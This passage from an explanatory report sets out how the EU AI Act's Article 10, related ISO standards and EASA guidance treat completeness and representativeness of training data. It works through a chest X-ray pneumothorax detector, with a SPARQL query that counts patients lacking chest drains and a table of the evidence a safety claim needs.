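A passed check can also increase users' trust in a model more than the model deserves. The team defines trust as a user's willingness to be vulnerable to a model's decisions. If a passed check makes drivers watch the road less closely while the detector still misses tow trucks, they are worse off. The check can prevent some of the errors that a reviewer would otherwise have to catch, but it does not justify removing the reviewer.

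### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 10 of the AI Act sets requirements for the training data of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose, and to be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible". Developers must consider the setting in which the system will work, including its geography. They must also have procedures for identifying data gaps that prevent compliance and for deciding how to address them.

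The article requires representativeness and, as far as possible, completeness. It mentions neither balance nor ontologies. It does not define completeness, so one developer could count single classes and another could count combinations, and both could call their data complete. Several data sets can meet the requirements together even if none does alone.

Article 10 does not yet apply in December 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because the supporting standards were late. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I.

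Even then, Article 10 will not apply directly to most of the systems in this field. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I*, an online copy of the list, divides product laws into two sections. Medical devices, toys and lifts are in Section A, where Article 10 applies. Motor vehicles, railways, unmanned aircraft and, since the 2026 amendment, machinery are in Section B, where only a few other articles apply. Article 10 therefore does not directly cover a detector that recognises tow trucks for a car or signals for a train.

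Similar requirements can still apply to these products through the laws for each industry. When the European Commission adopts certain aviation rules, it must take the requirements for high-risk AI into account. For machinery, it must add corresponding requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission can also limit how Article 10 applies to Section A products already covered by laws that give equal or better protection, and has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

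Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A manufacturer that retrains such a system on a repaired data set could therefore have to comply, depending on whether retraining counts as a significant change.

The amended Act also requires a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This duty does not cover components available to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose AI models. A developer who downloads an open-source pretrained detector may therefore have no right to learn what was in its training data.

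### What the standards add

Companies that follow a harmonised standard, one that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, are presumed to comply with the part of the AI Act that the standard covers. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. No data quality standard yet gives companies this presumption of compliance.

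The main safety standard for road vehicles is ISO 26262, which Rabe says prescribes a safety case. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise from a system's limited performance rather than from faults, but it does not explicitly support managing data sets. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, directly addresses AI in road vehicles, and the data properties it covers include completeness and representativeness. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue sooner than a full international standard, and it is not a law.

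*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, from engineers at Qualcomm, describes existing standards as high-level guidance. It proposes turning the data properties in ISO/PAS 8800 into measurable requirements and tracing each one to a safety goal. Queries could supply many of these measurements.

ISO/IEC 5259 is a series on data quality for analytics and machine learning in any industry. Part 2, published in 2024, defines measures of data quality, including completeness, representativeness and balance, but leaves the pass marks to the user. A company could calculate the measures from the counts that SPARQL queries return, or from a spreadsheet.

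In its machine learning guidance for companies seeking approval, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for data that is complete and representative of the operational design domain. Unlike Article 10, this guidance is not legislation. Rabe counts 72 objectives in EASA's publications and plans to map formal descriptions of the domain to them.

None of these documents requires developers to use an ontology. Checking the data against one is one way to produce the evidence, and an assessor could reasonably accept another.

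### One requirement and its evidence

Medical software is a good test because Article 10 will apply to it directly. Consider a program that detects pneumothorax, the trapped air described earlier, in chest X-rays. Article 10 requires its developers to identify relevant data gaps and how to address them. They know that models can learn to look for the chest drain instead of the trapped air, so they add drains to their ontology and count the patients who have a pneumothorax but no drain:

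```
SELECT (COUNT(DISTINCT ?patient) AS ?n)
WHERE { ?xray :ofPatient ?patient ;
              :shows :Pneumothorax .
        FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?xray :shows :ChestDrain . } }
```

The query counts patients because several X-rays of one person add little variety. If nobody had labelled the drains, every X-ray would appear to have none and the count would be badly wrong, so the developers have to label drains in the whole set before they run the query.

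Suppose the query returns 200 patients and the developers have set a minimum of 500. They record the gap, obtain X-rays of 300 more such patients, and run the query again. The two results, with the dates and the versions of the ontology and data, are good evidence that they identified this gap and filled it. To support a claim that the program is safe for patients without a drain, they need more:

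| What the developers must show | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 500 patients are enough | A learning curve that has levelled off |
| The labels are correct | A radiologist's review of a random sample |
| The data suit the hospitals that will use the program | A comparison of patients, scanners and forms of the disease |
| The model learned from these data | A record linking the model to this version, and whatever is known about its pretraining |
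| The program finds untreated cases | A separate test on patients without drains, from other hospitals |
| The result stays valid | Monitoring after release, with named events that trigger a new check |
| A miss does not lead to serious harm | A trial of the program together with the doctors who will use it |

The separate test provides the strongest evidence. If the program finds the pneumothorax in all of 59 randomly chosen patients without drains, the developers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 5% of such patients. The 500 patients in the training set can't support such a figure, however varied they are. But without the ontology's entry for chest drains, the developers might not have known to test these patients separately.
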